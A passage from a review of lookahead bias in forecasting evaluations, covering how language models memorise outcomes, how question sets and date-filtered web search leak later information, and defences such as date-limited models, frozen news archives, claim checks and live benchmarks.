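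The recalled portfolio is the most useful of the four because it shows that GPT-4o remembers currency returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, and its gains came between 2008 and the October 2023 cutoff, with little before or after. The original strategy still had a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 to 0.85 after the part it shared with the recalled portfolio was removed, so leakage probably does not explain most of its returns. Data after the cutoff can't confirm this because they cover only 12 months, and a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1.

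### Errors on either side of June 2024

In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce TimesX, a benchmark that pairs numerical series with dated text. They scored two language models and two time series foundation models on 120 weekly series of Google search interest, before and after June 2024, the language models' cutoff. The table gives each model's MASE, where lower is better.

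| Model | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time series model | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Time series model | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The language models' error rose by about 12% to 15% after the cutoff, while the time series models' error rose by less than 2%. As a result, Gemini beat TimesFM before the cutoff but lost to it afterwards.

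The time series models' results show that the later numbers were not much harder to extrapolate. These results cannot separate leakage from recency as causes of the language models' loss, because time series models use no news and so have no recent knowledge to go out of date.

These series record what people searched for, so they are only an indirect guide to prices or output. TimesX also contains exchange rates and commodity prices, but this test left them out. It has no monthly or quarterly series because Liu and colleagues thought the period from July 2024 to August 2025 would yield too few values, about 13 monthly or 4 quarterly ones for each variable.

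### Can a backtest recover forecasting ability?

The argument that such backtests are unsafe goes back to *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024). Its tests assume that some events can't be predicted from the information a forecaster had, so a model that predicts one must have had it in its training data. Sarkar and Vafa found this leakage when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

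In 2025, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that GPT-4o could state closing values of the S&P 500 with an error below 1% for dates within its training period, but did much worse for later dates. They conclude that nobody can determine a model's forecasting ability from its forecasts for a period it was trained on. A skilled forecaster with no memory of 2015 could produce the same forecasts for that year as an unskilled model that had memorized the outcomes, so the forecasts alone wouldn't show which one had skill. Zhang and Stadie prove the same point for Brier scores.

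Llama put nearly all its probability on "unknown" for about 42% of company-days, and a researcher could try to avoid leakage by scoring it only on those days. An answer of "unknown" is some evidence that the model does not remember the outcome, but not proof, because a model that cannot recall a price from a date may still recognise the headline and what followed it.

The safe alternative is to use only data from after the cutoff, which works for share prices but leaves too few observations for quarterly series. There are only 11 quarters of growth figures after a December 2023 cutoff, up to the third quarter of 2026. If those quarters were as variable as the ones in the nowcast study, a test on them could detect a difference in error only if it were at least about 19% to 28%.

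### Instructions and anonymised text

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is the easiest defence, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* showed that it is unreliable on news questions, and it has also worked poorly on economic series. Lopez-Lira and co-authors found that models still recalled past values when told to respect a historical boundary. Arunkumar and colleagues report that no current model passed the first of Eliseev and Seleznev's 2026 tests, which use false dates to check macroeconomic forecasts. The conference version of *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* also discusses the limits of prompting and recommends models whose training data end before the forecast period.

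Removing names and dates takes away some of the cues for recall, but also information that a forecaster would legitimately use. If a company's name adds two points of accuracy through background knowledge and three through memory of the outcome, removing it lowers accuracy by five points, and an evaluator can't tell from the scores how much of the drop came from each.

The information lost by masking text can affect results more than recall does. Wu and colleagues found this in transcripts of earnings calls, according to *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026). Glasserman and Lin found that a trading strategy based on GPT's reading of headlines did better within the training period when they removed company names. They think that general knowledge of a company distracts the model from the news, and that this outweighed any help from memory. Removing names also does not guarantee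 against recall, since Lopez-Lira and co-authors found that models could still identify masked data.

### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to its words. A researcher could then discard forecasts on texts the model had seen. *MemGuard-Alpha* tried this with seven models and 42,800 prompts, dated 2019 to 2024, on 50 large American companies.

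The second version of the paper withdraws the first version's claims of a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 and an improvement of 49%. Roy and colleagues had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own, and had treated dates about 21 days apart as consecutive days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. After the corrections, dropping the weakest model worked better than every filter based on membership.

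For a given date, the tests identified which models had that date in training with an AUC of up to 0.99. They did so by telling the models apart, since some models give higher scores than others to any text. When the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

Arunkumar and colleagues could check a membership test directly because the training text of the model OLMo-2 is searchable. The latest central-bank document they found in it was dated November 2, 2022, a year before the developer's stated cutoff. Among documents of the same type and year, the test did not distinguish those in the training text from the rest (AUC 0.54).

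The change in Lookahead Propensity seems to reflect a similar view. An earlier abstract, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), based the measure on detecting whether a prompt had appeared in training. The June 2026 version uses a question about the date alone. This tests for knowledge of the outcome, which matters more for a forecast than whether the headline was in the training data.

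### Correcting the output

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models to adjust a large model's answers without changing the large model itself. They train one small model on the later information and the other on information the forecaster is allowed to have. When the first gives a word a higher probability than the second does, the method lowers the large model's probability for that word.

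Suppose the large model gives "up" 90% and "down" 10%. The small model with later information gives 80% and 20%, and the small model without it gives 50% and 50%. At full strength, the method multiplies 0.9 by 0.5/0.8 and 0.1 by 0.5/0.2, which gives 0.5625 and 0.25. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 69% and 31%. Part of the recall survives in this example because the small model had learned the outcome less firmly than the large one. The user can strengthen the correction, but needs some way to tell how much is enough.

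In a test on company takeovers that Google's Gemma 3 had memorised, the method significantly reduced recall with almost no loss on a general knowledge benchmark. Merchant and Levy report that the correction can become noise if the small models use a different answer format from the large one. Their finance tests covered takeovers and the choice of airline shares, so they do not show whether a corrected model forecasts as accurately as one trained only on data from before the forecast date.

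### Models trained only up to each date

The closest counterpart to a time-blocked split is training a new model for each forecast date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Training each model on about 100 billion tokens of web text took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The 2018 model forecasts 2019, the 2019 model forecasts 2020, and so on, as in a rolling-origin evaluation.

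Even when the web text is filtered by date, later information can enter a model when developers teach it to follow instructions, usually with examples written by people or newer models. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues built their examples from each year's own documents, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words.

Date-limited models are weaker than ordinary models of the same size. In the largest of these efforts, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The table gives the average score on seven tests of common sense and reading.

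| Model | Parameters | Date-limited series | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 | 1.5 billion | Yes | 48.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 2024 | 4 billion | Yes | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | No | 58.5% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | No | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | No | 69.2% |

Kelly and colleagues write that users of their model have to give up "very little" performance. This is true for everyday physical reasoning, where it scored 78.9% and the larger Gemma scored 80.0%, but on easy science questions it scored 54.4% and the larger Gemma scored 81.8%. On average, their model only matched a Gemma a quarter of its size.

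The date limit probably causes little of this gap. The model in the table was trained on text up to the end of 2024, about as late as Gemma, so the gap comes from the amount of training, the choice of text and the method. Among the twelve DatedGPT models, the average benchmark score rose only from 39.4 for the 2013 cutoff to 41.8 for the 2024 cutoff. Time-limited training is expensive mainly because the developer has to pay for a new model at every date.

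These models also give a cleaner measure of leakage in share prices. Yan and colleagues used 61,290 daily company headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean condition, the previous year's model labelled each year's headlines. In the leaky condition, the 2024 model labelled all of them. Each cell gives the gain in next-day return, in hundredths of a percentage point per standard deviation of the signal, followed by the Sharpe ratio.

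| Model | Clean | Leaky |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 / 3.20 | 33.0 / 3.65 |
| Kelly and colleagues, base model | 29.6 / 3.37 | 32.7 / 3.52 |
| Kelly and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 5.9 / 0.86 | 9.7 / 1.46 |

Leakage raised the gain by 17% and 10% for the two models that predicted returns well. ChronoGPT showed no such pattern, but it had little predictive power in either condition.

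The paper's abstract gives a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4. This figure comes from a regression of returns on the clean signal, sᶠ, and on the difference between the leaky and clean signals, sᵇ − sᶠ. Rearranging it shows what the coefficient on the difference measures:

β₁sᶠ + β₂(sᵇ − sᶠ) = (β₁ − β₂)sᶠ + β₂sᵇ.

β₂ measures how much the leaky model's label adds to the prediction when the clean model's label is already known. Two imperfect labels for a headline usually predict better than one, so β₂ would tend to be positive even if neither model had been trained on data from after the headline. A fairer control would replace the leaky model with another clean one and compare the two values of β₂.

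He et al. compared their date-limited ChronoGPT models with a much larger Llama model on a similar task and found comparable Sharpe ratios. They concluded that leakage was modest in that setting. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes the models as giving a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy, and suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size. Such a comparison mixes the effect of leakage with the effects of other differences in training, a problem that the two conditions in the DatedGPT experiment largely avoid.

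Old text can also distort a model's reading of a period. *NoLBERT* (2025) trains only on text from 1976 to 1995, partly because phrases change meaning. For example, "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century.

All date-limited models so far are much smaller than the models people use to forecast. A clean backtest of a model with 4 billion parameters shows how well that model would have done in 2019, but not how much better a far larger model would have done with the same information.

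## News questions and date-filtered search

A backtest can leak even if every question is dated after the model's training cutoff. The model's weights then don't contain the outcomes, but whoever assembled the questions knew them, a developer may have trained the model further on related questions, and a search tool retrieves old news from today's web.

### Questions that give away their answers

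Logical leakage occurs when a question's presence in the test is enough to work out its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 could include this question only because she had already died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster who knows when the backtest takes place can therefore answer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

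If a question with a distant deadline has already resolved, the answer is usually "yes". Suppose a researcher takes 100 questions from 2023 about whether something will happen before 2036, and keeps the ones that had resolved by January 2024. Questions about events that had not happened by then are still open, so the researcher drops them, and nearly every remaining question has the answer "yes".

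A benchmark by Halawi and co-authors asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. An audit in the *Pitfalls* paper found that at least 3.8% of that benchmark's questions had resolved early in this way. In a benchmark by Tao and co-authors, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

The effect on the score depends on what the model would otherwise have forecast. If it would have given each of these events a 40% chance, its Brier score on them would have been 0.36. Answering 100% instead would lower its average score over the whole benchmark by 0.014 if such questions make up 3.8% of it, and by 0.036 if they make up 10%. The audit does not show that any model made this deduction, which requires knowing that the test is a backtest. But a model fine-tuned on questions chosen the same way could learn the pattern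 without knowing the reason for it.

The remedy is to use a question only if the researcher could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied a similar rule to questions from the prediction market Polymarket, testing only on those originally scheduled to close by the time they assembled the data. The rule excludes many long-range questions, which are already scarce.

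### Questions written from later news

Prediction markets supply few questions, so some researchers have language models write them from news articles published after the event. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so these questions tend to be about events that occurred. One question in a dataset by Dai and co-authors asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is "yes". The *Pitfalls* paper estimates that over 90% of the dataset consists of such questions, though it calls the estimate subjective.

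To see how much these clues reveal, the researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer from the wording alone. All the training questions predated the test questions. The paper's main text reports accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, but its appendix reports up to 80% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. Whichever is right, a model this old with no articles to read must have relied mostly on the wording.

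When the researchers rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still answered 55% of the four-option questions correctly. It scored only 55% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site, where guessing would presumably score 50%. Some datasets add a near-copy of each question with the opposite outcome. This balances the answers but doesn't remove questions that are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

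Sometimes a question's text contains the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025, each with a short background and rules for settling the answer. They instructed the model not to include the answer, but over 40% of the questions they selected contained it. A second model removed about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting questions, and a text search found the rest.

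An 8-billion-parameter model became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, some of which leaked their answers, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. It improved when trained instead on 30,000 questions without these leaks. Leaks in training questions can therefore lower a model's accuracy on clean questions, even though leaks in test questions raise its measured accuracy.

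### The order of training questions

Several groups now train language models to forecast by rewarding accurate probabilities. The training questions are often about related events, so a random split causes the same problem as in panel data. For example, if the training set asks who will win the general election in November and the test set asks who will win a party's primary in June, the model learns who won in November and can infer who won in June.

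Shuffling the training questions harms training even if the test questions all come later. A model that has already trained on a question about November events is rewarded for "forecasting" June events from memory, so it learns to recall outcomes instead of weighing evidence.

Sorting the questions by date only partly solves the problem. The *Pitfalls* paper points out that a model trained on the questions in date order already knows about earlier events when it reaches the next question. If its original training ended in April 2025 and it has since trained on every question up to February 2026, a question about March 2026 gives it practice at forecasting one month ahead, not eleven.

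Sorting also fails when questions run for different lengths of time. Suppose question A asks in January about December, and question B asks in February about March. If the researcher sorts by resolution date, B comes first, and the model knows what happened in March when it makes A's January forecast. If the researcher sorts by forecast date, A comes first, and the model knows what happened in December when it forecasts March. Sorting avoids leakage only if each question's forecast date falls after all the previous questions have resolved, which rules out most questions that overlap in time.

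### How trained forecasters split their questions

Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions in chronological order, showing the model each one only once. They write that repeating the questions caused severe overfitting because the model "learns the future", but they give no figure. Their 1,265 test questions all have forecast dates after the last training question resolved. On these, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Logical leakage in 3.8% of the questions could produce a larger difference, 0.014, so their rule about closing dates matters.

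In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, and tested it on March to May 2026. They asked about each event on several dates, which gave 3,965 training tasks. Tasks about the same event share an outcome, so they have to stay on the same side of the split. Ye and colleagues chose between versions of the model using a validation set of separate events that closed in January and February 2026. The training data also cover those months, so the validation set could favour a version that had memorised related outcomes. This would not inflate the final score, because the test months come later.

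Chandak and colleagues trained on questions up to April 2025, when the developer released their base model, and tested on questions from May to August 2025. They drew the test questions from different news outlets so that the model could not benefit from learning a particular outlet's habits. Their validation questions date from July, so a little information from the test period could have reached the model through the choice of settings. An audit in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found no question number in both the training and the held-out data, but comparing numbers cannot detect differently worded questions about the same event.

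A thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), trains the model in a single pass and uses the last 128 questions for validation, so the model had not seen them when it forecast them. It also reports that eight of 1,024 news summaries contained the market price at the time of the forecast or a figure close to it. The thesis counts these as leakage, but they are not temporal leakage in the sense used here, because the price already existed on the forecast date.

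Of these works, only Chandak and colleagues report comparing training orders. They found no notable difference between sorting by resolution date and shuffling, which is some evidence that shuffling did not damage the finished model. However, they had only 207 validation questions and could have missed a small difference. They also tested both versions on later questions, so their comparison does not show how much a random split would inflate a score. No one seems to have published a measurement of that inflation for forecasters trained on news questions.

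The closest evidence comes from share prices. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026) predicted from a news article whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the next trading day. They trained on articles from before April 2025, tested on articles from June 2025 onward, and compared the results with those from random splits of the same 49,799 articles. Their score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for perfect prediction. FinBERT in the table is a language model trained on financial text.

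| Information used | Model | Random split | Dated split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Words and 31 numerical features | Random forest | 0.157 | 0.032 |
| FinBERT's encoding of the title | Logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| FinBERT's encoding of the title | Random forest | 0.154 | 0.051 |
| Title | FinBERT, fine-tuned | 0.112 | 0.064 |

As in the civil war studies, the more flexible models gained most from the random split. Xue and colleagues report inflation of 1.1 to 6.5 times, but these ratios are unstable when the dated score is close to zero. The 6.5 comes from a random-split score of 0.076 and a dated score of 0.012, and on another dataset a dated score of 0.001 produced a ratio of 28.9. The differences in the table are more informative, but they may still overstate the effect on news questions, because articles about the same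 company in the same week share much of their outcome, while questions about elections or court cases probably overlap less.

### Date filters on web search

Forecasting systems usually read recent news before answering. In backtests, researchers commonly restrict the search engine to pages dated before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the date filter excluded pages dated after the question opened.

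The searches returned 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, or roughly 100 per question. A language model rated what each page revealed, from 0 (nothing useful from after the date) to 4 (the answer). About a third of the pages from each engine contained some later information. The table gives the share of questions with at least one page rated at or above each level.

| Most revealing page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
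|---|---|---|
| At least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least a major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that people also labelled, the model gave the same rating 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

Most forecasters read far fewer than 100 pages, so they may not open a leaking page even when a question has one. If five of 100 pages leak and a forecaster opens ten at random, it has about a 42% chance of opening at least one leaking page. The real chance may be higher, since a page that contains the answer is likely to rank well for the question.

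Later information got past the filters in several ways:

- Updated pages: a database of missile launches, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023.
- Related articles: a 2016 article had a link beside it to news of a missile launch in December 2023.
- Wrong dates: a page that gave 2020 as the date of its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Missing events: a timeline of relations between the United States and Iran up to 2025 contained no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

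Older questions leaked more. On Google, about 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because publishers have had less time to update the newer pages. A backtest on recent questions is therefore likely to have less leakage, but still a substantial amount.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts by giving a language model, gpt-oss-120b, different groups of the pages that Google had returned.

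| Pages the model read | Average number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with at least a weak hint | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Only pages with at least a major leak | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The gap between 0.108 and 0.242 is close to the largest effect that leaking search results can have. The test used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, which the researchers chose because at least one page revealed the answer. The model also read the leaking pages without the 70 or so harmless ones that would normally surround them. If a model gained 0.134 on the 41% of questions with a page that revealed the answer and nothing on the rest, its average score would improve by about 0.055. This estimate is rough because the 41% covers questions from all years, and a major leak helps even when it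 doesn't reveal the answer. An improvement of 0.055 is still more than four times the gap between Turtel and colleagues' model and o1.

The clean pages hardly helped, since the score with them, 0.242, was almost the same as the score without any pages. Chandak and colleagues found that retrieved news raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. The two results are compatible because their search included articles published until a month before the question resolved, whereas El Lahib and colleagues stopped on the day it opened.

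Search can leak even when every page predates the cutoff, because today's search engine selects which pages to show. The *Pitfalls* paper reports that a search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics. The date had no special link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Such results reveal to a forecaster which topics later became important.

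### Filtering the pages

A second language model can read the search results and remove any that leak. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combines this with a search engine's date filter, data tools that return values only up to the forecast date, and a block on web addresses named in the question, where the outcome may appear.

Murphy had another company's model audit 2,272 search results. The model classified 341 as leaks, and the filter had removed 320 of those. The filter had also removed 577 harmless results, or 30% of all the harmless ones.

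The filter missed 21 leaks, or 1.5% of the results the forecaster saw. But the forecaster reads many results for each question, so it saw at least one leak on 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which it used web search. These figures depend on the judgement of two language models, the filter and the auditor. The filter removed a page about typical June weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, and the auditor flagged a harmless page about Ethiopia because the title of one link had a later date.

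Removing a page that leaks later information also removes what a forecaster would have read there at the time. The *Pitfalls* paper notes that the original version may have contained evidence for the wrong outcome, so removing it can make the backtest easier. Turtel and colleagues instead dropped the whole question from the test set when OpenAI's o3 found later information in the question's headlines.

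### Frozen copies of the news

A frozen archive avoids the problem of updated pages. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) draws on 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl News, which saves copies of news pages as it visits them. The study dates each article by the visit, because the dates printed on the pages range from 1995 to 2029. A saved copy cannot contain anything written after the visit, so this rule excludes later edits, newer sidebar links and the effects of wrong dates. None of the 10,000 articles the system retrieved broke the rule.

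The main drawback is incomplete coverage. Chandak and colleagues, who use the same archive, point out that Reuters and the Associated Press no longer allow Common Crawl to copy their pages. A news archive also lacks the company reports and databases that a forecaster might consult.

They also leave out all articles from the month before each question resolves. Newspapers sometimes report events late, so the answer may be public before the question's supposed resolution date. The gap guards against this, but the forecaster loses the most recent legitimate news.

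Even with a frozen archive, the ranking of search results can leak later information. Chandak and colleagues use a 2025 model to choose articles, and it may associate old topics with later events, as Google does. The *Pitfalls* paper suggests ranking by simple word matching or with an older model, though the results may be much worse. El Lahib and colleagues report that FutureSearch's system shows forecasters only saved pages but ranks them with live Google searches.

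### Checking each claim

A third approach checks the forecaster's reasoning. TimeSPEC, the method proposed in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, works in four steps:

1. The model searches with a date filter and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into separate claims and looks up when each one became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the checker examines in the same way.
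4. The model makes a final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

The study compared TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 older questions, whose outcomes the models could have memorised, and 827 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-35B. The leaked share is the fraction of the reasoning's influence on the forecast that comes from later claims.

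| Method | Leaked share, older questions | Leaked share, newer questions | Brier score, older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 0.6% | 0.195 |
| Claim check without search | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.201 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 16.7% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.161 |

The newer questions isolate the effect of search, because the models could not have memorised their outcomes. Date-filtered search raised the leaked share from almost nothing to 17%, and the figures for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were similar. TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share to between 2.7% and 4.2% for the three models.

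These figures probably overstate how well TimeSPEC works. Its checker and the audit that measures the leaks sort claims by the same scheme and look up dates with the same search service, so they are likely to miss the same leaks. A claim check also cannot remove what the model remembers but does not write down. In one test, Qwen ranked five healthcare companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020. It got the order right, with Moderna first, and cited the pandemic. After the checker removed the explicit claims about COVID-19, Qwen's ranking was still correct except for one swapped pair.

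Across 100 such rankings, TimeSPEC scored 0.613, against 0.704 for the model that was only told to respect the date. Random orders average 0.5, and a perfect order scores 1. The study presents 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic, but part of the lead over 0.5 could still come from memory. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, where older precedents contain most of the useful evidence, all four methods scored between 0.813 and 0.835, so the check lowered the score by at most 0.022.

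Checking every claim requires many extra model calls and searches. *TEMPO* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to respect the forecast date, so it needs only one pass to answer.

El Lahib and colleagues did not test any defences, and the published leak rates are not comparable because Murphy counts search results while the TimeSPEC study measures influence on the forecast. For a model whose training ended before the forecast date, the strongest protection is probably a frozen archive that dates each page by when it was crawled, because it does not depend on a language model's judgement of each page. Page filters are more useful when the evidence is not in any archive. Claim checks are slower, but they are the only one of the three that can also catch outcomes stored in the model's weights, if the model writes them down.

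## Live forecasts compared with backtests

In a live test, the evaluator records the forecast and then waits for the outcome. This excludes future information, because no training text, search result or choice of questions can reveal an outcome that has not happened yet. Live tests also rule out both kinds of overlap in the training data of time series foundation models, because no related series can contain data from after the forecast date.

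### How live benchmarks collect forecasts

ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and Stadie's questions, is the best-documented live benchmark for language models. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe how it works:

1. Every night, software adds new questions to a bank and drops those that have resolved. The bank began with 6,435 questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites. The other five are datasets, such as share prices and counts of protests, and a template turns their figures into questions.
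2. Every two weeks, the organisers draw 1,000 questions from the bank. They do this ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people on 200 of them. AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which makes it harder to answer them by hand.
3. Each team submits its probabilities. For a dataset question, it forecasts the outcome at eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead.
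4. Software checks every night which questions have resolved and updates the ranking.

In its original design, ForecastBench scores an unresolved market question against the previous day's market price. A model that copies the price on the due date therefore starts with an almost perfect score, which worsens only as the price moves. But leaving out unresolved questions would favour systems that give high probabilities, because questions that resolve before their deadline mostly resolve "yes".

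FutureX collects forecasts every Wednesday. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes its four levels of difficulty, which range from multiple-choice questions with few options to open-ended questions about volatile quantities. The hardest level makes up 40% of the total score and the easiest 10%. Wang and colleagues report that FutureX does not measure calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time.

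The M6 competition applied the same design to numerical series. Every four weeks in 2022 and 2023, teams forecast how the returns of 100 shares and funds would rank over the next four weeks and submitted a portfolio. The organisers scored both once the returns were known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) says that M6 highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

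### How many questions a comparison needs

Small differences in accuracy take many questions to detect. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 from question to question. To detect an average gap of 0.02, a researcher needs

n = (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.02)² = 35² = 1,225 questions.

The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples the required sample size to 4,900.

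Comparing similar forecasters takes fewer questions because they tend to be wrong on the same ones. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, scored several systems on up to 1,417 questions. Their confidence intervals imply that the difference in scores has a standard deviation of about 0.13 between two versions of Google's Gemini that read the same research, and about 0.20 between agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Detecting an average gap of 0.02 would take about 350 questions for the first pair and 800 for the second.

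These figures assume independent questions. If the questions come in groups of five about the same event, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions required rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, from 1,225 to about 2,700. ForecastBench's eight dates for one dataset question form such a group, so eight forecasts of the same share price provide much less information than eight unrelated forecasts.

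### Bench to the Future

One compromise is to write the questions and save the web pages while the outcomes are still unknown, then run the forecasters later. The forecasting company FutureSearch built its benchmark this way, as Wildman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bench to the Future*. The first edition had 299 questions, with tens of thousands of pages for each. The second edition is Liptay and colleagues' set of 1,417 questions, with about 10,100 pages for each. FutureSearch asked these questions in October 2025, and they resolved by December.

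Some tests use a frozen archive and questions whose writers did not know the outcomes. A forecaster that runs later cannot read pages newer than the archive. Researchers can score it as soon as the questions have resolved, and can repeat the test with any number of systems on the same evidence.

Leakage is still possible because live Google searches rank the saved pages and newer models may have trained on later text. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025.

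The third edition has 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, the best single model on it, has a May 2026 cutoff. FutureSearch (2026) looked for leakage in several ways. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered none of five questions about hard-to-guess events of May 2026, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models.

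These checks make widespread memorisation unlikely, but five recall questions are a small sample. The absence of near-certain forecasts is also weak evidence, because partly remembering an outcome can greatly improve a model's Brier score without making it certain. FutureSearch accepts that recent knowledge may have helped Claude Opus 5, since a model that knows the news of spring 2026 can search more precisely.

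Wang and colleagues point out that the method also requires someone to collect the pages before the events, so researchers cannot build such a set later for a period whose pages no one saved.

### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In 2024, Phan and co-authors claimed that their AI system forecast better than a crowd of people. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by the forecasting site Metaculus and others.

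The gap of 0.0018 is too small to support the claim, even if nothing leaked. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the difference on 177 questions is about 0.019, about ten times the gap. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 150,000 questions.

The system's score also depended on Platt scaling, which uses a formula fitted to earlier forecasts to move probabilities towards or away from 50%. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts were not scaled.

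Danny Halawi, one of ForecastBench's authors, reported informally in September 2024 that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. Discussion afterwards suggested that misdated articles and confusion over the model's cutoff had let in later information, and Liptay and colleagues also refer to documented leakage in the approach. None of these sources measures how much leakage improved the score.

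### Matched systems, live and backtested

The cleanest way to measure leakage would be to run a system live, then backtest the same version on the same questions. The published comparisons only approximate this.

Liptay and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct comparison of live forecasts and backtests. A live run with Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.138 on 1,417 questions, where lower is better. They later gave the same research summaries and prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.129. The difference of 0.009 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.016) combines any greater skill in the newer model with anything it had learned about the outcomes. If the newer model was at least as skilled as the old one, leakage through its training accounts for no more than about 0.016. The comparison excludes leaks through search, because both models read summaries from the live run.

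*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested one system in a backtest and live, but on different questions. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.108 (lower is better) in a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the median of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On 64 live market questions in August 2025, it scored 0.100, which is better by 0.008, although leakage in the backtest should have made the live score worse.

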